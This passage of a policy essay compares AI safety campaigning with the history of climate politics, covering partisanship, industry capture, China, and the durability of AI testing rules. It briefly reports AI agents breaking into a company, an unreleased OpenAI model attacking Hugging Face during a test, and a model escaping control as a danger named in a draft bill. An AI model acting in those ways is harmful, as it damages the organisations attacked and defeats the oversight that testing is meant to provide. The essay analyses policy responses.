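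3. Many of them wrote off China, which now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels.
4. They relied on facts and fear instead of subjects close to people's lives. In a survey by the AI company Anthropic, 64% of people worried about losing jobs to AI and only 27% about rogue AI.
5. They expected a crisis to force action. The essay borrows the philosopher Roman Krznaric's view that a crisis changes things only when a disruptive movement and ready-made ideas are also present. AI has had a crisis and has plenty of ideas, but it lacks a broad movement.

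Governments do need to prepare for AI accidents, but the security argument for climate policy led to funding for adaptation far more readily than for emissions cuts. If AI campaigners stress preparation, officials may gladly accept it and stop there.

### Can campaigners prevent a partisan split?

Heninger's advice assumes that campaigners have some control over whether their cause becomes partisan. *A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan* suggests the split may have been inevitable once climate policy threatened the profits of fossil fuel companies, because each side was strong enough to win over a party. The reviewer doubts that environmentalists could have produced a Republican counterpart to Al Gore.

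Others think any subject that American voters care about enough will become partisan, whatever its advocates do. Anton Leicht argues similarly in *Seductive Salience* that once voters care about AI, politicians will attach it to whatever they were already campaigning on, such as corporate power or the culture war. He expects the fate of AI rules to depend more on prices and unemployment than on the rules' merits. Leicht would like experts, companies and legislators to settle the rules that need precision while few people are paying attention. He accepts that this delays the public's say, and admits that the objection troubles him a great deal.

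The climate record offers some evidence that measures pass more easily when they attract little attention. The security argument's clearest success in Congress was the 2017 vote to keep a study of climate risks to military bases, a cheap and narrow measure that few voters noticed. But state laws on children and chatbots have attracted a great deal of attention and still passed with large majorities from both parties.

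AI may also already be too prominent an election issue for quiet deals. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in one exit poll in November called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines how American states passed AI laws between 2019 and 2022, when few voters were paying attention. It draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and on debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Legislators cooperated easily while neither party was identified with the issue. Sponsors called on academics whom both sides trusted. They also attached AI to whichever policy field had the friendliest politics, a tactic Jacobson and her colleagues call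 "subsystem shopping". Recasting AI risk as a matter of security or children's health is much the same tactic.

Agreement became harder as AI got mixed up with subjects that already divided the parties, as lobbyists organised, and as legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones. The evidence is limited, because only about 2% of the legislators who were emailed replied and the case studies covered only laws that passed. Still, the difficulty with stronger measures fits the climate record well, since Republicans accepted storm-proofing military bases but objected to emissions limits. Staying silent on other issues or keeping a low profile would not have removed that objection.

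Climate change divided parties less outside the United States, so campaigners elsewhere may have less to fear from a partisan split. Some people argue that even the American split did limited damage, because cheap solar panels and batteries achieved much of what laws did not. American power companies reached Obama's 2030 target eleven years early without his plan. Newman doubts that the same will happen with AI, since he thinks safe systems are unlikely ever to be cheaper than unsafe ones. If he is right, AI campaigners need legislation more than climate campaigners did, and a partisan split would harm them more.

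### A few companies and a useful product

Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that AI may therefore be the easier problem, at least for now.

Legislators can target AI more precisely than emissions. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous systems. It would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and brought in at least $500 million the year before. Emissions rules also applied to a limited number of carmakers and power companies, but opponents could tell voters that the rules would raise the price of their next car. Few voters would notice a test that six or seven companies had to pass, which should make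 both the security and health arguments more effective.

Having few AI companies to regulate is an advantage, but it also makes capture by industry easier, because a few rich companies can organise quickly. In August 2025 a network of political funds called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the AI industry, according to Transformer. The advantage may not last. Researchers at GovAI, a research group on AI policy, argue that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

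AI's promised benefits are a bigger obstacle for the health argument than for the security one. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. Doctors who argued for closing a coal plant could promise its neighbours cleaner air. Delaying an AI model gives patients no comparable benefit, and its developer can say that the delay causes deaths. One of the attorneys general who sued OpenAI over harm to children also said he expected AI to cure cancer.

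People don't expect rules about children's chatbots to hold back medical research. That may be part of why these rules pass so easily, and why they do little to slow the development of more capable models.

Who expects to gain may matter as much as the size of the benefits. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, which draws on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that parties' ability to exploit AI as an issue will depend on whom the public sees as its winners and losers. Coal miners knew early on that they would lose from climate policy, but many people are still guessing whether they will gain or lose from AI.

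### Less time and less agreement

Ten years passed between the petition to regulate greenhouse gases and the EPA's endangerment finding, and another seven before a hostile president took office. AI campaigners may not have that long. Newman recommends a long-term strategy but expects AI to move faster than climate change, "possibly much faster".

Durability means something different for AI. A rule that lasts four years might cover the most dangerous period, or it might go out of date while still in force. For example, a rule that covers only models costing more than $100 million to train will miss dangerous models if they can be trained for less.

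Speed also makes the danger easier to present as a security matter. In 2007 the retired officers were mostly describing the distant future, but AI agents have already broken into a company. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the kill switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face.

However, the bill apparently would not have covered the attack that the two legislators were responding to. It covers only incidents outside "structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released.

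Climate scientists also agree with one another far more than AI researchers do. Thermometers can measure warming, whereas Newman notes that nobody can objectively measure the risks of AI. Scientific agreement never closed the gap between the political parties, but it seems to have helped in law. In 2026 the EPA dropped its attack on climate science and based its repeal of the endangerment finding on arguments about its legal powers. A regulator who made a similar finding about AI and health would have weaker evidence, so opponents could attack the facts as well as the regulator's legal powers.

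The security argument depends less on consensus, because military planners expect to prepare for uncertain dangers. But a planner who prepares for a possible AI catastrophe will also prepare for the possibility that China gets ahead in AI.

### A rival that wants the same technology

Climate change has no enemy behind it, and American legislators were much more willing to spend money when they could name China as one. A rival state therefore makes the security argument about AI more likely to lead to action, as American export controls on chips suggest. It also makes the argument easier for opponents of regulation to take over, because they can cite the same rival as a reason not to regulate.

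*Notes from the other existential risk* warns against assuming that China will always obstruct. China helped wreck the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, but it now installs more renewable power than the rest of the world combined, though it remains by far the largest emitter. The essay suggests that talk of an arms race may suit American companies that would like to avoid strict rules, but it doesn't recommend trusting China without verification. China also had a commercial reason to build solar panels, and it is not obvious what the equivalent incentive would be for AI safety.

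The hardest difference to deal with is that AI is itself a military asset. President Trump used energy security to promote fossil fuels, but he had to change the subject from warming to energy supply. Hardly anyone argues that burning more coal protects against floods. With AI, the threat and the proposed defence can be the same technology. If hackers use AI to attack power stations, a defence minister may want more capable AI to find the weaknesses first. An official can fully agree with campaigners about the danger and still conclude that the country should build AI faster. That would fit the nine-country study in which people who saw AI as riskier tended to be more supportive of military AI.

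This makes the security argument about AI even more open to capture than the one about climate change was. Talking about China less would not solve the problem, because armed forces would want the technology anyway.

Campaigners have reasons not to give up on the argument. Newman suggests that limits on the spread of nuclear weapons may be a better model for AI than climate policy in some respects. Governments wanted those weapons and still agreed to restrict them. The United States and the Soviet Union also eventually capped their own arsenals, but only after building them for more than twenty years. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, whereas AI systems would be much harder to count.

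Armed forces also have their own reasons for caution, since a weapon that acts without orders endangers its owners. Officials who think in terms of security are likely to support testing, guarding models against theft, and warning rivals about accidents, but they are much less likely to limit how capable their own country's models become.

### Developers who warn about their own product

For much of the climate movement's history, few people in the fossil fuel industry admitted there was a problem. Newman counts it as an advantage that many AI developers do admit there is one. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, takes the opposite lesson from Exxon's record of misleading the public. He told Transformer that campaigners shouldn't trust any of the leading AI companies, because they are all in the same race.

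A draft law from Anthropic gives both men some evidence. Oil companies generally did not send Congress draft limits on oil. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill Anthropic sent to members of Congress would make the largest developers test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators would review the companies and tell the Commerce Department about any imminent danger within 72 hours.

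But the company also proposed limits on the government's powers. Officials could block a model only if they could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. The law would also override some state rules. A high bar may be sensible for a power to ban products, and because the test is about future risk, a judge would not have to wait for a disaster. Still, regulators could not stop a model on weaker evidence.

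Warnings from developers make the security argument more productive, because legislators get workable text and at least one company that will support it, but they also let the industry set the terms. The industry is also divided. OpenAI's leaders have called for tighter regulation, while its co-founder Greg Brockman is among the backers of Leading the Future.

The warnings may do less to persuade voters. Conservatives in the Engagious focus groups were not very impressed to hear that AI executives were worried.

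### One duty in three places

If the government wanted to test the most capable AI models before companies release them, it could do so through agency practice, an executive order, or a law passed by Congress. Each of these routes has a close equivalent in climate policy.

| Where the testing rule sits | Example in AI | Closest climate example | How a hostile government could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
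| Agency practice | The American AI centre's voluntary agreements with developers | Climate planning at the Pentagon | A memo from the head of the department |
| Executive order | President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 | President Obama's 2016 order on climate and security | A new order |
| Statute | The American AI Security Act, still a bill | The Clean Air Act and the endangerment finding | A repeal in Congress, a long rulemaking, or neglect |

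Trump's officials renamed the AI centre but kept its testers, so its testing has already survived one change of government. Pentagon climate planning also survived his first term, but it collapsed in his second, when he appointed people who opposed it. Judging by the climate record, voluntary testing will last as long as the people in charge want it. Since the centre has stopped publishing its reports on individual models, outsiders might not notice if the tests became a formality.

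An executive order is more visible but hardly harder to reverse. Obama told agencies in September 2016 to consider climate change in national security planning, and Trump revoked the instruction six months later. Trump also rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had included disclosure rules for developers. His own order of June 2026 creates no duty. It lets developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The next president could make it stricter in January 2029, and the one after that could reverse the change.

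A statute should last longer. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models for 30 days before release, or 60 if the agency needs more time. The agency would look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to act on its recommendations before releasing the model.

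The endangerment finding showed that a legal duty takes time to undo. An AI testing law might hold up better in court, because Congress would have named AI in it. Opponents of the finding could argue that nobody in Congress had carbon dioxide in mind when it wrote the Clean Air Act.

The bill has a weakness that the Clean Air Act did not. If the government fails to finish a review in time, the developer may release the model. A president who disliked testing could leave the reviewers' posts empty, and every model would then pass by default even though the law was still in force. When the EPA declined to regulate greenhouse gases, Massachusetts could sue. A testing law would need to give someone a similar right, and even then a court case would take far longer than 60 days.

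Many proposals would also weaken the states, which have been the most persistent defenders of climate rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an early version of the FRONTIER Act, which sponsors from both parties are still negotiating. A Senate draft would let Washington block unsafe models but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress removed the state rules and a later president neglected the federal one, there would be no effective rules left. Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws, but by late November she had not published the text.

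Whether a law lasts also depends on which parties voted for it. The Inflation Reduction Act passed with one party's votes and lost much of its content when the other party took over, while the climate provisions in the defence acts, which passed with votes from both, are still in force. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has published an AI safety plan that includes a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Democrats would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, which would make any law that passed more likely to last.

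We can't predict everything about such a law from the climate record, because every hostile change of president in it was from a Democrat to a Republican. Much of the government's current work on AI security began under Trump, so the next change may be from a Republican to a Democrat. The climate record has no example of a Democratic president inheriting a Republican security programme.

The duty to test AI models would give the NSA an early look at the most capable hacking tools in the country, whereas climate rules gave intelligence agencies nothing they badly wanted. The NSA would probably defend that access under any president, so the duty might last a long time. But officials could come to value it more for what they learn about using the models than for keeping dangerous ones off the market.
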